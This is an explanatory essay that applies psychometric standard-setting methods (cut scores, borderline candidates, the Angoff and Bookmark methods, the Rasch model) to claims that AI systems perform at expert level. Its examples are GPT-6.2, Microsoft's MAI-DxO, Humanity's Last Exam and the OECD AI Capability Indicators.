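# Setting standards for claims of expert-level AI performance

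## What a cut score is and what an expert-level claim asserts

Standard setting is the branch of educational and psychological measurement that deals with how high a score must be to earn a label such as "competent", "proficient" or "pass". Medical licensing examinations, school reading tests and language tests for foreign students all depend on such decisions. The point on the scale where the label changes is the cut score, which many testing bodies call the passing score or pass mark. Psychometricians, the specialists who design and study such tests, have been publishing methods for setting cut scores since the 1950s. AI developers now attach similar labels to AI systems, describing them as working at graduate, PhD or expert level on the basis of a test score.

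On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Nobody could check this claim from the heading alone. A reader would need to know which ability it concerns, such as building a spreadsheet or judging whether the spreadsheet answers the client's question. They would also need to know whose work the models' outputs were compared with, such as a first-year analyst's or a partner's, and what result would have been too low for OpenAI to keep the heading. A buyer would also need to know what good test results imply about how the models will perform in an actual office.

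Part of the difficulty is that "standard" has more than one meaning. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow users' templates and the conventions of a field more closely. Meeting an industry standard in that sense means following house style, which a document can do perfectly and still be wrong. The ambiguity is old. Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, begins with a car's "standard equipment", which may include very little, before narrowing the term to a standard of performance.

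A year earlier the company had been more explicit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented that model as the company's first to perform "at or above a human expert level". The evidence was GDPval, a collection of well-specified office tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders compared the model's work with that of professionals, and OpenAI reported that the model won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons. This roughly defines the ability, and the experts are "top industry professionals". If this was the first model at expert level, its predecessors must have fallen short of some cut score, but the claim doesn't specify one.

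### Benchmarks, items and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. People use it to compare AI systems. The score is the number this rule produces, most often the percentage of items the system got right. A human baseline is the set of scores that a sample of people got on the same benchmark.

A medical case from October 2026 has all of these parts. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI models act as a panel of doctors, each proposing a diagnosis before the panel settles on one. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) gives the details in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, whose headline begins "Better than a doctor". The items were 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the system's score was 83%, or about 252 cases.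 The two human baselines were 22% for physicians working without reference material and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches.

The size of the system's advantage depends on the baseline. The system was about 3.7 times as accurate as physicians without reference material and 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported "more than twice as accurate", which is true for either group.

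Some baselines record something other than correct answers. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must navigate unfamiliar environments, the human scores include how efficiently people used their actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for an earlier model, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation saying that Astra beat this baseline on 96% of the levels. In the English wording printed by The Next Web (2026), Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The phrase "on the benchmark" limits the parity to the test, whereas an expert-level claim is also about an ability.

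### Rank and competence

Psychometricians call an interpretation of a test score norm-referenced if it ranks the person against other test takers and criterion-referenced if it describes what the person can do.

In an invented example, a test for pharmacists has 40 dosage calculations. A panel of experienced pharmacists has concluded that safe work requires 32 correct answers. Ten trainees and ten qualified pharmacists take the test.

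| Group | Scores out of 40 | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 12, 14, 15, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 26 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 13.9 |
| Qualified pharmacists | 33, 34, 35, 35, 36, 36, 37, 37, 38, 39 | 36.0 | 1.7 | 34.3 |

The best trainee scored 26, the highest in the group, but this was six correct answers short of the 32 needed for safe practice, so the trainee should not be filling prescriptions. Among the qualified pharmacists, the same score would have come last by a wide margin. Changing the comparison group changes the trainee's rank but not the six-answer gap.

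Examiners have sometimes based pass marks on rank. Cizek mentions a rule that sets the pass mark one standard deviation below the group's mean, shown in the last column of the table. Among the trainees, it would pass nine out of ten, including one with only 14 correct answers. Among the qualified pharmacists, it would fail the two who scored 33 and 34, though both scores are above the level the panel considered safe. In 1954, Leo Nedelsky proposed basing the pass mark instead on the instructor's judgment of what is adequate, regardless of how the rest of the class performs. As criterion-referenced tests spread, "absolute" methods like this had displaced relative ones by the 1970s, though relative methods are still used in some places.

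Many claims about AI are still norm-referenced, comparing a model only with other models. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reports a first place in an evaluation spanning 24 areas of law, but a model could rank first at any level of legal competence. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work in the tables on the GPT-6 Astra page, five models scored 41.4%, 31.4%, 26.9%, 18.1% and 17.4%. Astra led by ten points but missed more than half of the available marks. That does not make it incompetent, since a good professional might score 30% on the same items. Somebody has to establish what level of competence a score of 41.4% represents before it can be used to judge Astra's competence.

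Even a ranking requires that all the candidates take the same test. OpenAI reported that GPT‑6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Newsroom America includes OpenAI's caveat that the Fable results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

Some statements about AI are criterion-referenced. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a threshold named "Critical", and the company judged that GPT-6 Astra meets it in cybersecurity. Expert-led assessments had found that the model, without its safeguards, could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choosing in hardened browsers. The judgment describes what the system can do, and it would be just as true if Astra ranked last among its rivals. According to The Next Web, reaching that level led the company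 to slow the release.

### The standard and the number

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist whom Cizek quotes, distinguishes the performance standard from the passing score. The performance standard is "the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose", a concept that people state in words, such as "safe work" in the pharmacist example. The passing score, 32 out of 40 in that example, is the point on a particular test's score scale that represents the standard.

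A cut score can change while the standard stays the same. If the examiners replace the 40 calculations with harder ones, 27 correct answers may show the same competence that 32 showed before. A different purpose can also require a different cut score on the same test. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, gives the example of a university that admits non-native speakers of English to its graduate school. The university may want more fluency from students of English than from students of mathematics, so it may need two cut scores for one language test. Calling a score "good enough" or "expert" therefore means nothing until someone states the purpose.

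A model can score very differently on two versions of the same test, as OpenAI's cybersecurity results show. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have encountered those vulnerabilities before, OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. If the cut score for an expert attacker were 75%, both models would pass the old version and fail the new one, even though "expert attacker" would mean the same thing. The new items may be harder, the scoring may be stricter, or familiarity may have raised the old scores. We cannot tell which from the percentages, so a cut score set for one version cannot simply be reused for the other.

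Standard setting is the process of getting from the words to a number. Cizek defines it as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number separating two or more degrees of performance. The model for this definition is due process in law, where a verdict's authority comes from how the court reached it. The definition doesn't assume that a true cut score already exists. In the Angoff method, for example, panelists estimate how a borderline candidate, someone who just meets the standard, would do on each test item. Whatever the method, the rules have to come first, so a threshold that someone picks after seeing the results would fail Cizek's definition, however sensible it looked.

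### Who decides

A licensing or certification board usually decides the cut score for a profession, and the state or district that runs the tests usually decides it for schools. These bodies rarely work out the number themselves. In Zieky and Perie's sequence, policymakers first say what decisions the cut score will serve and choose the levels, such as basic, proficient and advanced. Educators then write a level description for each, stating what people at that level know and can do. After that, a panel of judges, typically 10 to 15 people who know the subject and the test takers, works towards a score.

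Setting cut scores takes a lot of work. Zieky and Perie calculate that covering reading and mathematics in six school grades requires 36 level descriptions and 12 panels. With 13 judges on each panel and two days per meeting, that comes to 312 judge-days, plus 96 days of staff time. They also advise the organisers to keep records on the assumption that someone will later have to reconstruct and defend every step.

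The panel's cut score is only a recommendation. Zieky and Perie call it provisional; the operational cut score is the one that the responsible authority adopts, and the authority may change the panel's number first. It may decide that passing a marginal candidate is better than failing one, or it may lower the score so that fewer people fail through bad luck on the day. Psychometric methods cannot determine whether wrongly passing a candidate is worse than wrongly failing one. That judgment falls to a body that has to answer for the consequences, which is why Cizek insists on calling the panel's result a recommended standard.

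Expert-level claims about AI are made without this division of labour. In the medical case, as 박 reports, Microsoft's health team presented both the benchmark and the system that did well on it, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the outcome an important step towards medical superintelligence. The study was published in *Science*, but journal referees assess whether a study supports its findings and do not decide what level of skill a hospital should require.

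### Four premises

Written out, the reasoning behind an expert-level claim is short. A system scored *x* on a benchmark; *x* is at least as high as some value *c*; therefore the system performs at expert level. The conclusion needs four premises that the announcements seldom state:

1. The level is defined. Someone has said in words what an expert can do, and where expertise begins.
2. The cut score represents the level. A score of *c* on this benchmark stands for that description.
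3. The comparison group is the right one. The people whose scores give the word "expert" its meaning are experts in the work at issue, and they took the test under fair conditions.
4. The test measures the same ability in the machine as it does in a person.

The rest of the text examines these premises. Each can fail while the others hold, without changing the score. For example, MAI-DxO beat the physicians in Microsoft's study by a wide margin on the cases tested, whether or not the premises hold. The premises are needed to conclude from that result that MAI-DxO is "better than a doctor".

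The study's comparison group consisted of internists and general practitioners. 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that real hospitals send such difficult cases to specialists or teams. In psychometric terms, the study sampled one reference population, the group that gives a label its meaning, while many readers of the headline had another in mind.

The cut score also has a problem, though a less visible one. A developer who compares a system with a human baseline is in effect using the average of the human sample as *c*. No licensing board would set a cut score this way. The qualified pharmacists in the example averaged 36, and using that as the cut score would be too strict, since four of the ten would fall below the level of a qualified pharmacist. On the *New England Journal* cases the average is too lenient, because a system with 37% would have beaten the better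 of the two physician baselines and still have missed nearly two thirds of the diagnoses. MAI-DxO's 83% is far above that and may well exceed any cut score that a panel of specialists would choose, but nobody can establish that until a panel has chosen one.

One premise of an expert-level claim is that a test score predicts performance in practice. A medical board can treat an examination result as a sign of how a candidate will treat patients because the candidate has also spent years on wards under supervision, and because generations of doctors have taken similar examinations before going into practice. An AI system has no such history. Under validity theory, the part of psychometrics concerned with what conclusions a score can support, the step from test to practice requires separate evidence. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* notes that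 Microsoft's evaluation was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to look for that evidence.

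## Describing the level: who is just barely an expert

To define a level, testing bodies use a level description together with a borderline candidate, an imagined person who only just fits it.

According to Cizek, all standard setting refers to a hypothetical person of this kind or to an abstraction such as "borderline proficiency". In some methods, judges need this reference because they go through the test question by question and have to picture somebody answering. In other methods, they sort real test takers into groups such as competent and not yet competent, so they need a description of each group. The cut score marks the boundary between groups, so the person they picture should be at that boundary. Nedelsky's version was the "F-D student", who is between a failing grade and the lowest pass and knows just enough to reject the wrong answers that would attract a failing student.

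A judge who pictures a typical practitioner instead of someone who is just barely an expert will set the passing score too high, just as the average score of the qualified pharmacists would have been too strict a pass mark.

### From a policy to a person

The description starts from a policy definition, a sentence or two from the authority that will use the result. For the dosage test, it might be "A qualified pharmacist calculates doses safely without supervision." This is too general for judging a test question, so people who know the job turn it into a list of specific skills: converting between units, adjusting a dose to a child's weight, working out the rate of a drip and noticing when a prescribed dose is implausibly large.

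This list still fits someone comfortably within the profession, so the panel's last job is to find what separates the borderline candidate from the person just below. Both get routine conversions right, and both are slow at drip rates that take two conversions. But when a misplaced decimal point makes a dose ten times too large, the borderline candidate sees that the answer can't be right and starts again, while the person just below writes it down. The judges can then check which of the 40 questions, if any, require catching this kind of error.

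The judges also have to share the same picture of who is just barely an expert. Cizek passes on advice to train judges who know both the subject and test takers in the relevant range of ability, and to have them sit the examination themselves. Cizek also quotes the measurement researcher Lorrie Shepard, who called the standard "a psychological construct in the judges' minds". Without a written description, 13 judges may each have a different construct. Critics can at least read a written description, even if they dispute it, as they have with "proficient" on the main US school test.

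### Three meanings of "expert-level"

AI benchmarks usually come with an adjective, such as "graduate-level" or "PhD-level", rather than a level description. "Graduate-level" tends to indicate the kind of course that teaches the material. "PhD-level" refers to a credential, which universities award for original research on a narrow question rather than for a score on a broad exam. Benchmark developers often use the two labels interchangeably, although a first-year master's student and a new PhD may be five years of training apart.

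"Expert-level" is looser still. Applied to a set of questions, it can mean any of these:

- Experts wrote the questions.
- Experts find the questions hard.
- A competent expert should be able to answer the questions.

Only the statement about what a competent expert should be able to answer is a performance standard. Expert authorship doesn't show that a question requires expertise, because a professor can write one that any first-year student could answer. Difficulty for experts doesn't define the standard either, because someone could fail most of the hard questions in a field and still be an expert in it. The dosage calculations are easy for pharmacists, which is partly why they can show whether someone is fit to be one.

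### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from algebraic topology to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety built it with the data company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes it.

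The contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes and were offered co-authorship. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question advanced only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check. Human reviewers then refined the questions and narrowed them to about 6,000. The organisers and selected reviewers chose the public set and a private one from these.

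The organisers said they used two rounds of human review because a question might stump a model without testing advanced knowledge. According to Scale AI, every reviewer had a graduate degree in the relevant field. But the reviewer instructions printed in the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) did not set a firm human level. Questions should "usually" be at "a graduate / PhD level or above", but an easier question was acceptable if the models got it wrong. A handful of film and television trivia questions was also acceptable. In the first round, reviewers gave 3 out of 5 to a challenging question that needed knowledge "not graduate-level nor complex". In the second-round guide, the category "Okay to include" consists of questions that had usually scored 3. Neither rubric has a place to record whether a competent chemist should be able to answer a chemistry question.

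Discarding the questions that a model gets right also changes what a human expert would score. Suppose contributors write 100 chemistry questions, and a borderline expert can answer 60 of them. A weak model answers 20, including 18 that the expert can also answer. If the organisers discard those 20, the expert scores 42 out of 80, or about 53%. A stronger model answers 50, including 45 that the expert can also answer. If the organisers discard those 50 instead, the expert scores 15 out of 50, or 30%.

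| | No check | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions left | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Questions the expert can answer | 60 | 42 | 15 |
| Expert's score | 60% | 52.5% | 30% |

The chemist's knowledge is the same in both columns, but with a cut score of 50%, the chemist would pass the version that the weak model filtered and fail the other.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and o1 scored 8.0%. The *Nature* article acknowledges that such low scores are "partially by design", and the University of Sydney (2026) gives the same explanation. GPT-5, released after the exam, scored 25.3%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored below 50%. These figures track progress from one model to the next, but they don't show whether any model is above or below a human expert. Chemistry makes up 7% of the questions, so a chemist who answered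 all of those correctly and left the rest blank would score about 7%, slightly less than o1.

According to the *Nature* article, "high accuracy" on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers would demonstrate expert-level performance. This is defensible near the top of the scale, because a model that got almost everything right would have matched the question writers, each in their own subject, and few people would refuse to call it expert-level. At lower scores, the claim needs a cut score, which the article does not give. The article also gives no human score, although it describes a marked gap between the models and "the expert human frontier".

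Other researchers have described human performance on the exam in incompatible ways. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving the prompts of AI agents, calls the questions "challenging even for domain experts". *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by AI, puts human experts' average accuracy above 90%. Both cite the exam's preprint, which gives no accuracy figure for human experts.

An average above 90% is also hard to reconcile with the exam's audits. After two rounds of checking 200 questions each, the organisers estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. Experts who answered as they believed would therefore score about 85% at most. It is unclear whether the auditors were themselves experts, because Phan and colleagues describe them as expert reviewers from leading universities, while the *Nature* article describes them as students. On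 a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

### Level descriptions written for machines

The OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has tried to write proper level descriptions for AI. Its *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) sets out five levels for each of nine human abilities: language, vision, creativity, problem solving, dealing with other people, learning and remembering, monitoring one's own thinking, and, for robots, handling objects and carrying out tasks in real surroundings. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels describe what a system can do, whereas some other scales use percentiles of the human population. On the language scale, for instance, a level 2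 system produces grammatical sentences and a level 3 system reliably gets the meaning right.

More than 50 outside experts worked on the indicators over five years. They rated AI systems using benchmark results, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and used their own judgment where no test existed. The vision rating drew on a sample of 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half the sample performed at level 2, and only three applications reached level 4. The field was rated at level 3, the highest level at which robust performance was found.

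All nine ratings, which date from November 2024, were 2 or 3. Each applies to the best kind of system for that ability, so together they don't describe any one model. Creativity got a 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing system known for surprising strategies, but the experts considered language models typical of level 2.

The OECD's language rating shows that without a description of the borderline case, a rating can depend on how the rule is worded. The OECD's experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had most of the abilities listed at level 3, but they invented facts, reasoned unreliably and could not learn as they went along. They received a 3 under a rule that a system must have "most aspects" of a level. The OECD's chapter on methods has a stricter rule, under which a rating means that AI can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that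 level, although an individual system may lack some. A strict reading of "all" would have left language models at level 2. The experts could have prevented this ambiguity by writing down in advance which gaps a system may have and still just reach level 3.

The levels also reflect what is difficult for machines. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, computer programming is an example at level 3 and household tasks are an example at level 4. Most adults can do housework and far fewer can program, so a scale of human expertise would reverse the order. The creativity scale compares AI with the general population at level 4, where a wedding speech is an example, and with "world-class human creators" at level 5. The OECD acknowledges as a limitation that the scales sometimes compare AI with average people and sometimes with experts. It also notes a lack of formal tests for social interaction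 and creativity, and unresolved overlaps between the abilities.

The OECD published the indicators as a beta version. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post from June 2025, promised an update in early 2026 that would rate reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, uses the indicators, comparing them with the requirements of different occupations. But no revised edition of them appears on the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, or among the newest entries on the OECD's list of AI publications, which run to 17 November 2026. The available ratings are therefore two years old and predate most reasoning models.

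### A borderline expert in organic chemistry

A description for one science can be quite short. Suppose a laboratory wants to know who can work alone, and its policy definition is: "An expert organic chemist can plan and carry out the synthesis of a new compound without supervision." An invented first draft might look like this:

| Task | Just below the level | Borderline expert |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a synthesis | Adapts a published route to a closely related molecule | Devises a workable route to an unfamiliar molecule, though perhaps a long one |
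| Predicting a reaction | Names the main product | Also names the likeliest side product and explains why it forms |
| Identifying a product | Finds a structure that fits the measurements | Also notices when a second structure fits equally well |
| Handling a failed step | Tries new conditions until something works | Chooses an experiment that will show why the step failed |

With a draft like this, a judge can begin to sort questions. In one published sample from Humanity's Last Exam, the test taker has to classify each step of a three-step reaction that produces endiandric acid B methyl ester. A borderline expert who knows the standard rules for such reactions could probably work out the answer, so the question fits the description. In a sample from ecology, the test taker has to say how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. A very good ecologist might have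 no idea, and an employer would learn almost nothing about that person's competence from a wrong answer.

Specialisation makes the draft description hard to get right. A leading polymer chemist may not have planned the synthesis of a complicated small molecule for twenty years, and could fail the first task in the table. The panel could loosen the wording until every respected specialist passes, but then a good doctoral student would pass too. It could instead write a separate description for each specialism, but each would need its own questions and cut score. Humanity's Last Exam has about 175 chemistry questions, so ten specialisms would get 17 or 18 each.

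A panel could instead add a line about work outside the chemist's own area, where a borderline expert recognises an unfamiliar problem and asks a colleague. Humanity's Last Exam collects some evidence on this, because each model must state its confidence in every answer. Most of the models in the *Nature* article often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But the article reports this separately as calibration error, and a model's stated confidence doesn't affect its accuracy score.

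Judgment is harder to put into a written test. Forbus and Kyllonen, who wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale, argue that tacit knowledge and the ability to read messy everyday situations are crucial to human expertise, and that tests for people and machines often omit both. Humanity's Last Exam excludes much of this by design. Its organisers wanted short answers that a computer could mark, so reviewers had to reject most questions that asked for an explanation or a proof. Some contributors drew on their own laboratory experience, but reviewers then had trouble confirming the answers from published work.

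A chemist deciding whether to work on a failed synthesis for another six months has no answer key, and colleagues may still disagree about the decision years later. A written benchmark could show that a model predicts reactions and interprets measurements as well as a borderline expert. To claim that the model could also run a project, its developers would have to observe it running one.

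## Cut scores from judgments about test questions

A level description doesn't include a cut score. To set one, a panel can go through the test and judge how the borderline candidate would do on each question. Four widely used methods of this kind are Nedelsky, Ebel, Angoff and Bookmark, which differ mainly in what judges have to decide.

### Nedelsky: striking out wrong answers

Nedelsky's method works only for multiple-choice tests. The judge strikes out every wrong answer that the borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. The method assumes that the candidate then guesses at random among the remaining options, so the chance of a correct answer is one divided by the number of options left. Adding up these chances gives one judge's cut score:

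cut score = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₙ

Here *m* is the number of options left in each question, including the correct one.

If the pharmacists' dosage test were multiple-choice, one question might ask for the dose for a 12 kg child at 15 mg per kilogram, with the options 18, 180, 240 and 1,800 mg. A borderline pharmacist would notice that 18 mg and 1,800 mg are far outside the plausible range, so the judge would strike them out. That leaves two options, so the question would add 0.5 to the cut score.

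The panel's cut score is usually the mean or median of the judges' totals. Zieky and Perie also allow a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest totals. They advise organisers to announce the use of a trimmed mean beforehand, because the strictest and most lenient judges may otherwise suspect discrimination.

The method's weak point is its assumption of random guessing. A pharmacist who can do the calculation doesn't need to guess between 180 and 240 mg. A judge might think that 80% of borderline pharmacists would get the question right, but with four options the only possible ratings are 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1. The method often produces low cut scores. Cizek reports Shepard's explanation that judges avoid a rating of 1 because it implies that every borderline candidate would answer correctly. If the true chance were 0.8 on all 40 dosage questions, the borderline candidate's expected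 score would be 32, but a judge who rated every question 0.5 would set the cut score at 20.

Organisers also have to decide whether to show the judges the correct answers. Questions look easier with the answers beside them, which can push the cut score up. Without the answers, some judges will strike out a correct option. These mistakes can be useful, since a question may be defective if several judges make the same mistake on it, and a judge who makes many mistakes may be unqualified. Zieky and Perie suggest that the judges sit the test first and get the answers afterwards.

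### Ebel: difficulty and relevance

In Ebel's method, which dates from 1972, the judge sorts the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable). This makes 12 groups. For each group, the judge estimates what percentage of a large number of similar questions the borderline candidate would answer correctly. The cut score is the sum over the groups:

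cut score = (questions in group × expected proportion correct), added over all groups

Cizek gives an example in which five judges each classified all the questions on a 100-question test, for a total of 500 classifications. The judges put 94 of these in the "essential, easy" group, where they expected 100% correct answers, and 153 in the "important, medium" group, where they expected 70%. The expected percentage averaged 75.26% across all 500 classifications, so a candidate needed 76 correct answers to pass.

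The method assumes that judges can assess difficulty and relevance separately, which is hard when the most relevant questions also tend to be the easiest or the hardest. Judges also have to estimate difficulty even when the organisers already have figures from real test takers. In Cizek's example, 22 of the 500 classifications were "questionable", and it is unclear why those questions were on the test. Leaving them out would raise the cut score to about 76.5%.

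### Angoff: the chance of a correct answer

William Angoff published the Angoff method in 1971, crediting it to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. In the main text, he describes a version in which a judge gives one point for each question that a "minimally acceptable person" could answer and zero for the others. In a footnote, he suggests that judges could instead state the probability that such a person would answer correctly. *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) traces the modern method to this footnote and ranks the method among the most researched and most used.

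For one judge, the formula is:

cut score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here *p* is a judge's estimate of the probability that the borderline candidate answers a question correctly. The panel's cut score is again the average over the judges. If a judge rated all 40 dosage questions at 0.8, that judge's cut score would be 32, as in the pharmacist example. If the judge could use only ones and zeros, it could be 40, because the borderline candidate would probably get each question right.

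The method also works for written answers. For a question worth six points, judges estimate how many points borderline candidates would earn on average.

Probabilities make some judges uncomfortable, so organisers often ask them to imagine 100 borderline candidates and say how many would answer correctly. Cizek reproduces the ratings of 13 judges who did this for 10 questions, in multiples of ten. In the first round, Judge 10 gave the questions 60, 90, 60, 60, 60, 50, 60, 60, 30 and 40. The average is 57, so this judge expected a borderline candidate to get 5.7 questions right. The averages for all the judges were:

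| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 79 | 68 | 77 | 67 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 72 | 66 | 57 | 69 | 76 | 82 | **72.6** |
| Round 2 | 78 | 70 | 78 | 71 | 75 | 77 | 74 | 77 | 69 | 63 | 72 | 77 | 79 | **73.8** |

Averaging the same ratings by question gives the same cut scores:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
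|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 63.1 | 59.2 | **72.6** |
| Round 2 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 75.4 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.9 | **73.8** |

The cut score rose from 72.6% to 73.8%. On a 10-question test, a candidate needs 8 correct answers either way. On a 100-question test, the pass mark would rise from 73 to 74, which is small compared with the uncertainty from having only 13 judges.

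The individual ratings changed more than the average did. The lowest judge's result rose from 57 to 63, and the highest judge's fell from 82 to 79. Only Judge 6 changed no ratings. The panel became more optimistic about the three questions it had rated hardest and slightly less optimistic about the four it had rated easiest.

### Between the rounds

Cizek does not say why these judges changed their minds. In the procedure that Zieky and Perie recommend, the judges announce their ratings for a question, and the panel moves on if the ratings are within about 10 percentage points of each other. Otherwise, a judge with one of the highest ratings and a judge with one of the lowest explain their reasons. Everyone can then change their rating, but nobody has to agree. A judge may have missed a trap in the question or pictured a typical practitioner instead of a borderline one.

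Discussion can also mislead judges. Cizek cites a review by Fitzpatrick, who concluded that people already leaning towards a position tend to become more extreme after discussing it, especially on subjective matters. After discussion, judges can agree more closely without predicting more accurately how a borderline candidate would perform.

Many organisers therefore show the judges some data before the next round, usually the percentage of real test takers who answered each question correctly. If a judge expects 80 out of 100 borderline candidates to get a question right, but only 45% of all test takers did, the judge needs to explain the difference. The organisers have to remind the panel that the average test taker is rarely a borderline candidate. The organisers may also show how many people would fail at the provisional cut score.

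Such data can correct judges' mistakes about how hard questions are. *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006) cites research by Bejar in which judges typically overestimated how well people do on hard questions and underestimated how well they do on easy ones. Some specialists object that the data bring norm-referencing back into a method that was supposed to avoid it. Zieky and Perie reply that judges' ideas of what people should be able to do always depend on what they think people can do. For example, nobody would require a three-minute mile to pass physical education. Zieky and Perie would therefore rather give judges accurate figures than leave them to rely on their own impressions.

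The objection still has some force. Lin cites Cizek's warning that discussion and performance data pull the cut score towards whatever candidates already achieve. If the training of pharmacists got worse over ten years, a panel that relied heavily on recent results might lower the cut score too.

### Bookmark and item response theory

Some critics doubt that judges can estimate these probabilities, and a 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the Angoff method "fundamentally flawed". Lewis, Mitzel and Green introduced the Bookmark method in 1996 to make the task easier. According to Lin, 31 US states had used it by 2003.

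The organisers give the test to people to work out how hard each question is, then print the questions in a booklet, one to a page, from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads from the front and places a bookmark before the first question that the borderline candidate would not be likely to answer correctly. Judges usually do this three times, with discussion in between, and the final cut score comes from the median bookmark.

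A page number is not a score, however. To convert one into the other, psychometricians use item response theory, a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, the probability is:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, both measured on the same scale in units called logits. When ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty and 27% when it is one logit below. Analysts estimate the abilities and difficulties together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

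Other models in the family add parameters. One is *a*, which measures how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test takers. Another is *c*, the chance that someone with very little ability will still get the answer right, for example by guessing. With both, the formula becomes:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The Bookmark method makes the same assumptions as these models, mainly that the test measures essentially one ability, so that a single order of difficulty makes sense for everyone. Judges don't always accept the order. Lin reports that 15% of the panelists for Alaska's high school graduation exam disagreed with it to some degree. Teachers whose students have studied different topics may well disagree about which question is harder.

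Ordering by difficulty also leaves out importance. A hard question about a dangerous drug interaction may matter more than ten easy ones, but if it comes after the bookmark, a candidate can reach the cut score without being likely to answer it correctly. Because the cut score comes from the question just before the bookmark, a large gap in difficulty between neighboring questions can also distort it. If one question has a difficulty of 0.3 and the next has 0.9, a judge who wants a boundary at 0.8 has to accept 0.3. Wyse identifies such gaps as a source of bias. South Carolina added older questions to the booklet for its 2017 third-grade reading test to fill them, according to the state Department of Education's *2017 grade 3 reading SC READY standard setting report*.

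### How likely is "likely"?

The Bookmark method needs a number for "likely to answer correctly". Psychometricians call it the response probability, and the method's developers set it at two in three, or about 67%. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives the ability that a person needs to have a probability *P* of answering a question correctly:

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

At 50%, the logarithm is zero, so the required ability equals the question's difficulty. At 67%, the logarithm is ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.71. If the bookmark stays on the same page, requiring a 67% chance instead of a 50% chance therefore raises the cut score by about 0.7 logits, and requiring 80% raises it by about 1.4. *A Rasch-Informed Standard Setting Procedure* (Baghaei, 2009) gives an example in which going from 50% to 60% moves a boundary from 0.68 to 1.08.

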